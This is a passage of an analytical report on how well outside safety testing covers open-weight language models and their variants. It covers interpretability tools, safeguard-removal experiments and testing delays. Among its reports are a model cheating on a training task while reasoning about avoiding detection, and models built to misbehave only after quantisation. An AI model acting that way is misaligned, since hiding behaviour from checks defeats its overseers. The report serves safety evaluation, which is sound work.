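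Suppose a researcher invents a faster way to fine-tune models, tries it on Larch, and reports that training took half as long. The experiment required Larch's weights, and the paper adds to the count of papers using Larch, but it contains nothing about whether Larch is safe. Miller and colleagues found many papers of this kind. Of the 174 that fine-tuned a model, 149 did so to introduce new data, such as mathematics problems or chemistry questions. NVIDIA's *How Open Models Are Driving AI Research* (2026) counts 145 papers at ICML that cite its Nemotron models and datasets as a foundation for new research. This count shows that Nemotron is useful, but not that it has been well examined.

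Even research on a model's internals may have a purpose other than testing the model. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* includes SAEs for all 64 layers of Qwen3.8-27B, published within four months of the model's release. By those two measures, Qwen3.8-27B is one of the best-covered new models. But the SAEs' maker trained them only on programming text, to help build a smaller model that drafts Qwen's output ahead of time. They would probably be little help in finding out how Qwen handles a question about nerve agents.

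A model's name can also mislead readers about which model was studied. Six days after DeepSeek released R1, EleutherAI had an SAE for a "DeepSeek-R1" model with 1.5 billion weights. That was a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, so findings from the SAE may or may not apply to R1 itself.

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) distinguish evaluating what a model does from studying the mechanisms behind its behaviour. They conclude that researchers can't study the internal mechanisms of closed models at all, and that open weights are only sometimes enough, because the work may also require the training data or code. The three-to-one ratio therefore reflects what open weights make possible and doesn't measure how often anyone uses them to check a particular model for danger.

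### Whether findings carry over

If findings about one model held for others, researchers could work efficiently by thoroughly studying a few convenient models, such as Gemma and Qwen, and applying the results to Kimi or GLM.

The best evidence that SAEs can be reused across models comes from closely related models. McDougall and colleagues made SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by taking the SAEs for the pretrained versions and adjusting them on conversations. Earlier work at Google DeepMind had found that this usually preserves both the accuracy of the SAEs and the meaning of their features. Alibaba also relies on SAEs for pretrained models working on the chat versions, which most people use, since it trained the SAEs for six of the seven models in its suite on the pretrained version.

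Some findings also hold across model families. OpenAI researchers found "misaligned persona" features in a closed model. These features become more active when training on a narrow set of bad examples makes the model behave badly in general. According to Neuronpedia, Andy Arditi had found similar features in Qwen and Llama models by November 2025.

Other evidence suggests that interpretability findings and tools may not transfer between models. The probe for false statements that worked on Llama-3.1-8B failed at first on an Apertus model of the same size. Michaelov and colleagues warn that a model's internal state can change abruptly and unpredictably even when its developer only adds more training data from similar sources. Newer tools still need separate preparation for each model. According to Neuronpedia, this is true of the Jacobian lens, which can show intermediate steps that a model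 doesn't write down, such as "spider" when someone asks how many legs a web-spinning animal has.

Broad findings, such as the existence of a certain kind of feature, therefore seem to transfer fairly well between models, but exact measurements don't. Researchers know to look for features linked to bad behaviour in Kimi K3 because many other models have them, but they still have to examine Kimi K3 itself.

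Variants are an easier case because they inherit their base model's weights. In model diffing, researchers run the same text through both models and compare the activations. In the simplest form, they subtract one from the other:

$$\Delta(x) = h_{\text{variant}}(x) - h_{\text{base}}(x)$$

The difference between Larch and Larch-Clinic should relate to medical notes. If it relates to malicious software instead, someone should examine Larch-Clinic before a doctor uses it. Computing the difference takes little more than running both models, so it could be practical for many variants.

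Minder and colleagues report that narrow fine-tuning leaves "clearly readable traces" in these differences. McDougall and colleagues, who cite that work, list whether SAEs can also detect the traces as an open problem. A variant trained on many kinds of material at once would probably be harder to read. Diffing also can't reveal a flaw that the variant shares with its base model, since subtraction removes whatever the two have in common.

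Few people seem to publish complete comparisons. *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* trained one SAE on the original model and another on a fine-tuned variant to compare their features, but released only the first. Anyone who wants to repeat the comparison has to train the second SAE themselves.

### What internal study has found

None of the SAE suites described here has led to a published discovery of a dangerous capability or hidden behaviour in a released open-weight model that outside testing had missed. In Alibaba's main example of tracing a fault, a Qwen3 model put Chinese text into its answer to an English question. The team ranked the features by how active they were, found one associated with Chinese and suppressed it, after which the model answered in English. Anyone reading the original answer could have seen the fault, but examining the features helped to explain and fix it.

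Miller and colleagues describe how researchers edited individual layers of an open-weight model and found that even minor changes to one layer could lead to harmful answers on subjects including biotechnology and finance. Nobody could have learned this by sending prompts to the unedited model. But the weakness appears when someone alters the weights, rather than being a behaviour hidden in the model as released.

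The clearest discovery comes from a closed model. Anthropic's researchers developed natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate activations into ordinary text. Anthropic reports that when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the translations showed reasoning about how to avoid detection. Similar tools exist for open-weight models, but mostly for older ones. *NLA Models* (kitft, May 2026) provides versions for Llama, Gemma and Qwen, including one for Llama 3.3 70B, which was then 17 months old. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) invites others to contribute more.

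The lack of discoveries is weak evidence that there is nothing to find, because few people have looked and the tools are imperfect. McDougall and colleagues write that SAEs miss some features entirely and that researchers don't agree on how to measure an SAE's quality.

Outsiders also lack information that a developer has. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, much as the Qwen3 model did, and NLAs helped Anthropic find the training data responsible. An outsider who found the same fault in an open-weight model could suppress the feature, but usually couldn't trace the fault to its source without the training data.

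## Whether a test of one model covers its variants

Researchers have published direct safety tests of perhaps 130 variants, while Hugging Face hosts about 3.27 million models. Coverage of nearly all variants therefore depends on whether test results for a base model also hold for the models people make from it. Dangerous knowledge probably carries over to most variants, but refusals often don't, even when the variant's maker didn't intend to change them.

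### Variants tested directly

The best direct test of uploaded variants is small. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, searched Hugging Face for variants of four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and found about 2,700. They picked a varied set of well-documented variants of two of these models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, and added two groups of models with 8 and 27 billion parameters, testing 24 models in all on 15 public benchmarks. If each of the four groups includes its original model, at most 20 of the 24 are variants. The sample favours well-documented variants and deliberately includes some unsafe ones, so it isn't random.

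Studies of quantisation add more. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 45 quantised copies of six models. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, cites an audit of another 66 by Kharinaev and colleagues. The researchers probably made some of these copies themselves, and the two sets may overlap. Counting all of them anyway gives

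$$\frac{20 + 45 + 66}{3{,}270{,}000} \approx 0.004\%$$

or about one model in 25,000. A full search would find more tests, but even ten times as many would cover only 0.04 per cent of the hub.

It may be fairer to leave out models that hardly anyone uses. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, counted 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The downloads were probably counted over the previous month, because Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, describe the hub's download figure as covering 30 days. If all 131 tested variants were among these models, coverage would be 0.13 per cent.

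One study could raise the total a lot. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) cites Sokhansanj's 2025 profile of 8,608 safeguard-removed variants, which complied with 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests. Direct coverage of the hub would be about 0.27 per cent if Sokhansanj tested all of them, but closer to the lower figure if the compliance rate comes from a sample.

Researchers have tested many more variants that they made themselves, including more than 800 in three studies of fine-tuning. Those tests don't count towards coverage, since few people will ever download the models. But they help show how a particular kind of change affects a model, and so when a result for the base model is likely to hold for a variant.

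### What model cards report

Model cards offer a looser measure of testing, because an uploader who has tested a variant would probably mention it there. The older studies of cards are now mainly of historical interest. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) covered 74,970 repositories as of October 2022. About 43 per cent had a card, and 15.4 per cent of the cards had an evaluation section. *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (Taraghi, Dorcelus and colleagues, 2024) used data from 2023 and found that the amount of documentation had not increased over time.

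By July 2024 there were about 450,000 model cards. *RiskRAG* (2025) reports that 64,000 of them had a section on risks, but only 2,672 of those sections were unique. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), which seems to use the same cards, found no substantive information about risk in about 85 per cent of the sections. Cards have since become more common. In the records that Laufer and colleagues collected for their 2025 paper, 67 per cent of models had one, though half were no longer than about 238 words.

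Two studies from 2026 found very different rates of safety reporting. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models in January. All but two had a model card, and 75.2 per cent had material specifically about safety. Among the 97,940 busier models, Erfan and colleagues found a field on safety risks for only 9,555, or 9.8 per cent.

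Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of models, since large companies publish many of the top 500. The methods also differ. Chae and colleagues searched the text for safety-related words, while Erfan and colleagues used software that sorts a card's contents into fixed fields and may miss a warning in an ordinary paragraph. A smaller study, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), found that about 65 per cent of 100 cards covered safety evaluation, often superficially.

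None of these percentages measures how often models are tested. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often rely on general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content, without saying how anyone tested it. Even if all 9,555 cards with a safety-risk field reported a real test, about 90 per cent of the busier models would still have none on their cards. Uploaders can also copy a base model's results onto a variant's card, which makes an inherited result look like a new one, and any tests they run themselves aren't independent.

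### Which results carry over

Whether a test result carries over to a variant depends on how someone modified the model and what the tester measured. The table gives a judgement for each combination, based on the experiments described below. "Unknown" means that these experiments don't support a judgement either way.

| Change to the model | Dangerous capability | Refusals | Bias | Hidden behaviour |
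|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | mostly | usually at 8 bits, unreliable at 4 or fewer | unknown | not reliably |
| Harmless fine-tuning | probably, as an upper estimate | unreliable | unreliable | unknown |
| Merging | probably, if no parent adds knowledge | depends on the parents | unknown | unknown |
| Training on new dangerous knowledge | no | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Removal of safeguards | yes, for knowledge | no | unknown | unknown |

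### Quantised copies

A test of the original model seems most likely to cover a quantised copy, because the person making the copy only wants a smaller version of the same model. According to Kaya, a 4-bit copy is nearly as capable as the original, and capability is usually all that anyone checks. Kadadekar tested whether that check is enough by measuring the quality of ordinary answers and the rate of refusing harmful requests for each of 45 quantised copies of models with up to about 7 billion parameters.

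In nine copies, refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the main measure of quality improved or dropped by less than two points. Someone who checked only answer quality would have approved all nine. The worst was a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B. Kadadekar tested only 11 copies made with AWQ and GPTQ, two popular methods of 4-bit quantisation, and seven of them were among the nine.

The results for GGUF copies were better. In every copy with four or more bits per weight, the refusal rate, as judged by another model, changed by less than three percentage points. Larger drops began at three bits.

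A variant can also refuse more often than its original. Kaya made 4-bit copies of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and gave each copy and its original the same 400 jailbreak prompts. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0 per cent of them at full precision and 34.8 per cent at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5 3B showed no clear change on the jailbreak prompts, but its 4-bit copy complied more often in a separate test of how easily refusals can be overcome. Qwen3 4B showed no significant change in either test.

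Kadadekar had also tested Llama 3.2 3B and found that its refusals fell by 21 to 23 points under AWQ and GPTQ. The prompts were different, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, knowing that a file is a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B isn't enough to predict whether it will refuse more or less than the original.

Kaya's main experiment helps to explain why. Quantisation adds a small rounding error $E$ to the weights:

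$$W_{\text{4-bit}} = W + E$$

Kaya tested whether refusals are simply fragile, in which case any error of the same size should weaken them similarly. The test shuffled the real errors among the weights or replaced them with random noise of equal size. Individual versions still moved by up to several points, but in both directions, and the average change was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the estimated change in behaviour, and scaling them changed it roughly in proportion. The effect therefore comes from the specific pattern of rounding errors, which differs between quantisation methods.

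None of Kaya's 8-bit copies differed significantly from its original in how often it complied, although the verdict changed on 3 to 10 per cent of prompts. A user who tries a few prompts on both versions may well see a difference that doesn't reflect a change in the overall compliance rate.

Averages can mislead in the opposite way, by hiding real changes. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), small models refused 18.6 per cent of 250 safe prompts before quantisation and 19.1 per cent at 4 bits, pooled over all the models. But the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points for Qwen2.5 0.5B and fell by 15.2 points for Qwen2.5 1.5B.

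All of these models are small, and rounding may affect larger ones less. Deliberate tampering is more worrying. Kaya cites two papers by Egashira and colleagues which show that someone can build a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves once a user quantises it. Tests of the full-precision model alone would miss this. The papers don't show that anyone has uploaded such a model.

### Harmless fine-tuning

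Larch-Clinic, the hospital's fine-tune, represents what is probably a very common kind of variant, one made to do a particular job better. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, tested how such training affects refusals. They wrote 1,000 harmless examples with the help of an AI model, checked that none concerned safety, and translated them into eight more languages. They then fine-tuned six small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on one language at a time. Including the originals, repeats and runs with other settings, they had 357 models to test.

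Each model received 440 harmful requests in English, and models trained in another language also received the same requests in that language. Gemma 3 4B's compliance in English barely changed after training on the English examples. After training on the Portuguese examples, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original model had. Testing a Portuguese variant only in English could therefore miss most of the change, and testing only the original model would miss all of it. Most versions of the smallest Qwen model became less compliant, perhaps because training had damaged the model in general.

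Hawkins and colleagues chose strong training settings, so the size of these changes may not be typical, though refusals also drifted under milder settings. The changes had no consistent relationship with general capability. Some models became more compliant while their scores on a knowledge test fell, and others became less compliant while theirs rose or stayed level.

Results for real uploads look milder. Han and Takahashi scored their Llama-3.2-1B variants on a 100-point scale where higher scores mean safer responses. The seven community variants scored 3.1 points lower than the original on average, with a median loss of 2.0. (The paper gives an average loss of 4.9 points because it also counts Meta's pretrained version, which has not had the same safety training.) One variant lost 14.2 points and another gained 6.2. The Qwen variants showed no average loss on the safety scale, but they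 tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

The seven Llama variants also lost an average of 9.0 points on general knowledge and reasoning. A base model's capability score may therefore be too high for its fine-tuned variants. When assessing danger, overestimating capability is safer than underestimating it. Some specific skills may still improve, since people fine-tune models for that purpose.

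A variant's safety also depends on the fine-tuning method. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) made 235 conversational variants and 96 coding variants of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Adapters generally harmed safety less than methods that leave the weights alone and train a set of numbers that are placed before the user's prompt. Llama's safety was fairly stable, Qwen's improved slightly, Mistral's varied most, and Gemma's fell most.

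The safer methods are also the popular ones. Taraghi and colleagues collected the settings of nearly 50,000 variants on Hugging Face made with these lightweight methods. About 96 per cent used low-rank adapters, the type that the law student used on Larch. This may partly explain why Han and Takahashi's uploaded variants changed less than the worst laboratory ones.

Bias needs to be tested separately from safety. Taraghi and colleagues measured both safety and nine kinds of social bias, and found that improvements in one did not reliably come with improvements in the other. Some declines on particular subjects, such as sexual orientation and nationality, did not show up in the overall averages. A hospital that knows Larch treats patients of different nationalities alike can't assume the same of Larch-Clinic.

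Testers also cannot safely rely on results from a similar variant. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) covers 150 versions of two models, saved during fine-tuning. Two models trained on the same data with the same settings could receive different safety scores when only the random seed differed (the seed determines, for example, the order of the training examples). A test of the base model can therefore be only a rough guide to either.

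### Merging and new knowledge

There is less evidence on merging. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), researchers took five task-specific Llama 2 models that still refused harmful requests and merged them in all ten possible pairs. The merged models also complied with almost none of the plainly harmful requests.

Merging a model with one that lacks refusals weakens its refusals. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blends the chat versions of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B with their own pretrained versions in varying proportions. As the pretrained share grew, scores on a test of toxic text fell towards the level of the pretrained model. Scores on WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge quiz, hardly changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60 and 62 per cent, so merging altered the behaviour of these two models but had little effect on their hazardous knowledge.

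The paper also argues that such a merge must be at least as safe as the pretrained model, which anyone can already download. That is a reasonable expectation for a blend of two versions of the same model, and the results fit it, but averaging does not guarantee it. A merge of two different fine-tunes is less predictable. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that merged models may behave unsafely in ways that none of the models they were made from did. Someone has to test the hobbyist's merge of Larch-Clinic and the contract model to know what it will do.

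A capability result most clearly fails to apply to a variant when the variant has been trained on new dangerous knowledge. Suppose Larch's developer removed everything about dangerous pathogens from the training data, and outsiders then found that Larch knew very little about them. If someone later trains Larch on a large collection of such material, the old result is no evidence of how much the new variant knows about them.

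This kind of filtering is one of the more promising protections for open-weight models. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update on technical safeguards, notes evidence that it can prevent misuse more robustly than other methods, but describes protections for open-weight models overall as immature. A filtered model is safer partly because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. Testers would need to know how much data and computing that takes, which an ordinary test of the filtered model can't measure.

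The closest experiment is OpenAI's training of gpt-oss on biology, but OpenAI did not publish the resulting model. None of the studies of uploaded variants measured how many have gained dangerous knowledge. Such variants would be hard to count from model cards, since a variant trained on virology papers could be meant for a weapons programme or a vaccine laboratory.

### Removing safeguards

The best experiment on variants whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards comes from FAR.AI. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) released software that removes a model's safeguards and tests the model before and after. They applied it to five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and five Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion.

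They wanted to measure how much accurate help a model would give someone planning serious harm. Publishing a set of real weapons questions with correct answers would itself be dangerous, so they combined two substitutes. The WMDP quiz measured knowledge, using questions harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. A separate set of openly dangerous questions measured willingness to answer, without checking whether the answers were right. They multiplied the two:

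$$D = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

The safety gap is the value of $D$ after the safeguards are gone minus its value before.

Removing the safeguards had little effect on accuracy. In biology it ranged from about 55 per cent for the smallest Llama model to about 85 per cent for the largest, with or without safeguards. Compliance changed enormously. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of the dangerous questions, and the altered ones with up to 95 per cent. If we apply those two compliance rates to both ends of the Llama range, the gaps are

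$$0.55 \times (0.95 - 0.05) \approx 0.50 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.85 \times (0.95 - 0.05) \approx 0.77$$

These values are illustrative rather than measured, since not every altered model reached 95 per cent. They still show that the gap grows with size because larger models know more, a difference that refusals had been hiding. With safeguards in place, $D$ stayed below 0.05 for nearly all of the original Llama models, so testing only those would have made the small and large ones seem about equally harmless.

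$D$ makes small models look more capable than they are, because WMDP is multiple choice with four options and random guessing scores 25 per cent. The product also assumes that a model which answers harmless questions correctly will answer dangerous ones just as well. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate the danger, and that two model families are too few to show a general pattern. The finding that accuracy hardly changes matters most for inheritance, and it doesn't depend on the product.

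Attempts to remove safeguards also vary in how well they work. One of the seven Llama variants that Han and Takahashi tested had been modified to remove its safeguards, yet its safety score was only 1.9 points below the original's. An "uncensored" tag is the uploader's claim, and a base model's refusal score can't show whether it is true.

### Worst-case testing as a bound on a family

The best argument for inheritance is that testers don't need to predict each variant. They only need to know how dangerous the most dangerous one could be. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* takes a similar view of what such an assessment has to include, which is the harm a model could do after malicious fine-tuning. Let $C(v)$ be the dangerous capability of a variant $v$, and let $V_k$ be all the variants that someone could make from Larch with resources $k$, meaning data,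 computing power, tools and skill. Worst-case testing tries to find

$$M_k = \max_{v \in V_k} C(v)$$

If testers knew $M_k$ and it was low, they could stop worrying about misuse of any Larch variant made with those resources or fewer, including future ones. One expensive test would replace thousands of cheap ones. Most variant makers also have far fewer resources than a serious tester, since one person can train a low-rank adapter on rented hardware.

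The difficulty is that testers never observe $M_k$. They make a few variants of their own and report the best result, $\hat{M}$. If their resources are no greater than $k$, then

$$\hat{M} \le M_k$$

A high $\hat{M}$ proves that dangerous variants are possible, but a low one is only as reassuring as the attempt was good.

The attempt may fall short because others have better data. A tester can train Larch on published virology, but a state laboratory may have unpublished results, and a hobbyist may merge Larch with a variant that contains something the tester never considered. The bound therefore holds only for the kinds of knowledge the tester tried to add. It is most convincing for variants that add no knowledge, such as quantised copies and copies with only their safeguards removed.

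Tools also improve while the weights stay the same. A better program for running Larch as an agent, or a better training method, can let people do more with it a year after the test. A worst-case result should therefore include its date, and testers should repeat the test on models that remain popular.

Even with the same data and tools, a tester may do a worse job of removing a model's safeguards than an attacker would. In FAR.AI's results, one removal method typically lowered the quality of a model's ordinary answers by 10 to 30 points, while another hardly affected it. A tester who used only the more damaging method would have underestimated what the altered model could do. Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which small differences in training settings determined whether supposedly tamper-resistant safeguards survived.

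The gap seems to be widest for large models, which outside testers are also least able to alter. On a machine with eight high-end chips, the toolkit can remove safeguards from models of up to about 300 billion parameters. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama, FAR.AI had to write separate code and could use only one of its two methods. Some open-weight models released in 2026 are more than twice that size.

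Testers can at least check their bound against the variants of Larch that other people have uploaded. If any of these does better on the same dangerous tasks than the testers' own version, the bound was too low. Finding no such variant doesn't prove the bound right, but a bound that holds for fifty of the most capable variants deserves more trust than an unchecked one.

A bound on misuse doesn't cover other failures. The hospital wants to know whether Larch-Clinic gives safe advice and treats patients fairly, and a worst-case test of what an attacker could do with Larch doesn't show that. For misuse, the argument is sound enough that worst-case tests of important base models are a better use of effort than testing variants one by one. But the twelve prominent releases in the coverage table currently appear to have no independent bound that could apply to their variants.

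### One tested model and 1,000 variants

Suppose that outsiders have tested Larch thoroughly for dangerous knowledge and for refusals, and that it has 1,000 variants which nobody has tested. The mix below is an estimate:

- 190 quantised copies, in line with the share of GGUF conversions among Qwen variants
- 17 safeguard-removed variants, because *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identifies 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000, or about 1.7 per cent
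- 50 merges and 10 variants trained on new dangerous knowledge, both of which are guesses
- 733 harmless fine-tunes, which make up the rest

If no test results carry over to variants, only Larch itself counts as tested, so coverage is 1 model out of 1,001. If only capability results carry over, the knowledge test covers 941 of the 1,001. The exceptions are the 10 variants with new knowledge and the 50 merges, which may have gained some from their other parent models. If all results carry over, both tests cover all 1,001 models.

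| Assumption | Tested for dangerous knowledge | Tested for refusals | Tested for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inheritance | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Capability only | 94% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Full inheritance | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The evidence best supports the middle row, perhaps with some credit for refusals. If refusals carry over to half of the quantised copies, coverage for refusals rises to about 10 per cent. The 94 per cent figure could mislead, because the 60 models it leaves out include the 10 most likely to have become more dangerous. It also applies only to knowledge. If the outside testers had given Larch practical hacking tasks and left its refusals in place, Larch might have refused some of them, and its score would then have understated what the 17 variants with safeguards removed can do.

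A variant also can't inherit test results if nobody tested the model it came from. Cisco's results for Qwen3-32B may apply to variants of that model, but most of the 170,000 Qwen variants on Hugging Face probably come from other sizes or generations. For knowledge, a result for the largest model in a generation is a reasonable upper estimate for the smaller ones, because accuracy rose steadily with size in FAR.AI's tests. Size is a less reliable guide to refusals, since Llama 3.3 70B complied with dangerous questions much more often than the other original Llama models, including the larger one.

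Testers could check how well refusals carry over to variants by testing a sample. If they tested 60 of Larch's 1,000 variants, chosen at random, and none refused much less often than Larch, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of all the variants did. With 500 refusal prompts per variant, this should cost less than $60,000, and probably far less for small models. A sample of that size describes ordinary variants well but is a poor way to find rare ones. On average it would include about one of the 17 variants whose safeguards had been removed, and more than a third of the time it would include none.

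## How late results arrive, and what keeping pace means

Outside testers now tend to publish a first safety result on a famous open-weight model within about five weeks of its release. Among the summer 2026 releases with exact dates, the longest wait was 34 days, and one result apparently came out before the weights did. Whether this counts as keeping pace depends on the definition, since testers can meet one definition and fail another. Keeping pace could mean that testers cover a stable share of releases, that the number of untested models stops growing, or that results come out while they can still affect how people use a model.

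### Share, backlog and delay

Coverage over a given period is the number of releases tested, $T$, divided by the number of releases, $R$:

$$c = \frac{T}{R}$$

If releases grow by a fraction $g_R$ from one period to the next, and tests grow by $g_T$, coverage becomes

$$c' = c \times \frac{1 + g_T}{1 + g_R}$$

Suppose developers release 100 models in a year and outsiders test 20 of them. The next year, releases grow by 50 per cent and tests by 20 per cent, so outsiders test 24 models out of 150. Coverage falls from 20 to 16 per cent, even though outsiders tested more models. Coverage stays the same only if tests grow as fast as releases.

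The backlog, $B$, is the number of models that nobody outside has tested. With $r$ new releases a month and $t$ untested models receiving their first test, it changes each month by

$$\Delta B = r - t$$

Suppose monthly releases double from 10 to 20 and monthly tests double from 2 to 4. Coverage stays at 20 per cent, but the backlog of untested models grows by 16 a month instead of 8. If coverage holds steady at any level below 100 per cent, the backlog grows for as long as developers keep releasing models.

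A steady backlog doesn't guarantee prompt results either. If testers take models in order of release, the wait for each is roughly the length of the queue divided by the rate of testing:

$$W = \frac{B}{t}$$

If 10 models are released and 10 are tested each month, the backlog never grows and every model eventually gets a test. But if 60 models are already waiting, each result comes six months late. To bring the wait down to six weeks, testers would have to cut the queue to about 14 models.

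In practice, testers go straight to the newest important model instead of testing releases in order. Results arrive promptly, but coverage falls because the other models are left untested. If testers cover two of 10 releases within a week of publication, and later two of 20, those results arrive just as quickly, but coverage has halved and the backlog is growing more than twice as fast. Open-weight models roughly fit this pattern. GLM-5.3 had a government test within two weeks, while the coverage table lists no outside test for Llama 4, which came out 20 months ago.

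If outsiders tested 8 to 10 of RAND's 37 major families released over 16 months, the number of untested families grew by roughly 1.7 to 1.8 a month. Testers would have had to cover about four times as many families to stop it growing. Hugging Face gains about 76,000 models a month, so keeping its number of untested models steady isn't realistic. It probably isn't useful either, since most of those models have hardly any users.

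It seems more sensible to ask testers to report quickly on the most capable or most used models, and to cover a stable share of the rest, which they could choose partly at random. Speed should take priority because nobody can recall the weights once they are released. Even if testing covers a high share of models, when results arrive a year late, most of the people they could have warned will already have chosen their models.

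### The wait for eight releases

The table below shows the delay between a developer publishing a model's weights and an unaffiliated tester publishing a result on a dangerous capability or a safeguard. For the first four models, the dates are certain only to the month, so the last column gives the shortest and longest possible delays.

The other four have exact dates. GLM-5.2 was released on 16 June, according to CAISI (2026), which published its assessment on 17 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their results for Kimi K3 on 23 July. At that time, Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July. Interconnects reports that the weights of GLM-5.3 came out on 4 September and those of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model from the same family, on 26 August. The result for Flash comes from a single Anthropic experiment that Vonk describes in *Open weights, no brakes* (2026).

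| Release | Weights published | Outside result | Tester | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | September 2025 | CAISI | 213 to 272 |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | September 2025 | CAISI | 1 to 60 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | December 2025 | CAISI | 1 to 60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | May 2026 | CAISI | 1 to 60 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | CAISI | 31 |
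| Kimi K3 | due by 27 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | –4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26 August 2026 | 29 September 2026 | Anthropic | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4 September 2026 | 17 September 2026 | CAISI | 13 |

The median wait is between 7 and 47 days. Waits have probably fallen since early 2025, when R1's government test took at least seven months to arrive, but the later figures don't show that they are still falling. The four exact waits, in order of release, are 31, –4, 34 and 13 days, which are too few and too uneven to establish a trend.

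Even the fall in waiting time since R1 is uncertain. R1's wait was long partly because CAISI didn't publish its first report of this kind until September 2025. R1 was also the most liked model on Hugging Face, so somebody almost certainly published a smaller test of it sooner. The table's figures are best read as upper limits on the wait for a first result.

The table is also biased in the other direction, because it includes only models that somebody has tested. Adding Llama 4 and Qwen3.8-27B, two models from the coverage table that have already gone untested for more than 60 days, raises the median wait to between 22 and 60 days. If the rest of RAND's untested families were added too, more than half of the models would be untested, so the median would be impossible to calculate.

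Seven of the eight results come from CAISI, alone or with its British counterpart, AISI. Prompt public testing of famous open-weight models therefore depends heavily on one American office. AISI published nothing on the open-weight models released from January to September 2025 until nine to eighteen months after they came out. If CAISI took as long to publish, most of the waits in the table would be much longer.

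CAISI completed its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model's release and published it nine days later, so nearly a third of the wait came after the testing. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing a security consultant, that by 25 June, nine days after the release, users of Russian-language hacking forums were already discussing how easily they could get past the model's refusals. The article also quotes the software company Graphistry, which had already tried GLM-5.2 and recommended it for security work. A vendor's recommendation is not enough evidence to count as a safety result, but it shows that competent outsiders could have the model running within days.

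CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 came out 31 days after Z.ai released the model. Four weeks later, on 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2, and the report no longer described its newest model. Outside results can be out of date soon after publication because the developer has announced a newer model, although people go on using the older one.

### Attention fades faster than downloads

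Engagement with an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face's summary of Choksi and colleagues' *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*. This is the best available figure for how long testers have to publish a result before people lose interest in the model.

To see what this could mean for testing, suppose that attention decays exponentially with a mean of six weeks. This is an illustration, and real attention may follow a different curve. The share left after $t$ weeks would be

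$$A(t) = e^{-t/6}$$

After six weeks, $e^{-1}$, or about 37 per cent, would remain. Under this assumption, the same percentage of the model's total lifetime attention would still be to come. CAISI published its result on GLM-5.3 after 13 days, when 73 per cent would have been left, and its result on GLM-5.2 after 31 days, when 48 per cent would have been left. For R1, after at least 213 days, less than 1 per cent would have been left.

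That last figure can't be a good guide to R1's actual use, which shows the weakness of the illustration. The average could also be six weeks if people drop most models within days and use a few for years. The famous models that outsiders choose to test are more likely to be used for years.

Downloads probably fall more slowly than attention, and for some models they may hardly fall at all. The 200 most-downloaded models account for 49.6 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, and many of the most popular of these are years old. A company that has built a product around a model has little reason to replace it every six weeks, and people keep making variants of old models.

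A late result can therefore still reach many users. The embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, already years old, received more than 7 million download requests a day in 2026, while GLM-5.3 received about 59,000 a day in its first week. A warning issued tomorrow about a serious flaw in the older model would apply to over a hundred times as many daily downloads as a perfectly timed warning about GLM-5.3. But an embedding model can't write an attack on a browser, so the two warnings would concern very different harms.

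For deliberate misuse, neither curve matters much, because someone who downloads a capable model in its first week can keep it regardless of its later popularity. People who defend software can still use later test results to learn what to expect, but they need those results before an attacker does the same work.

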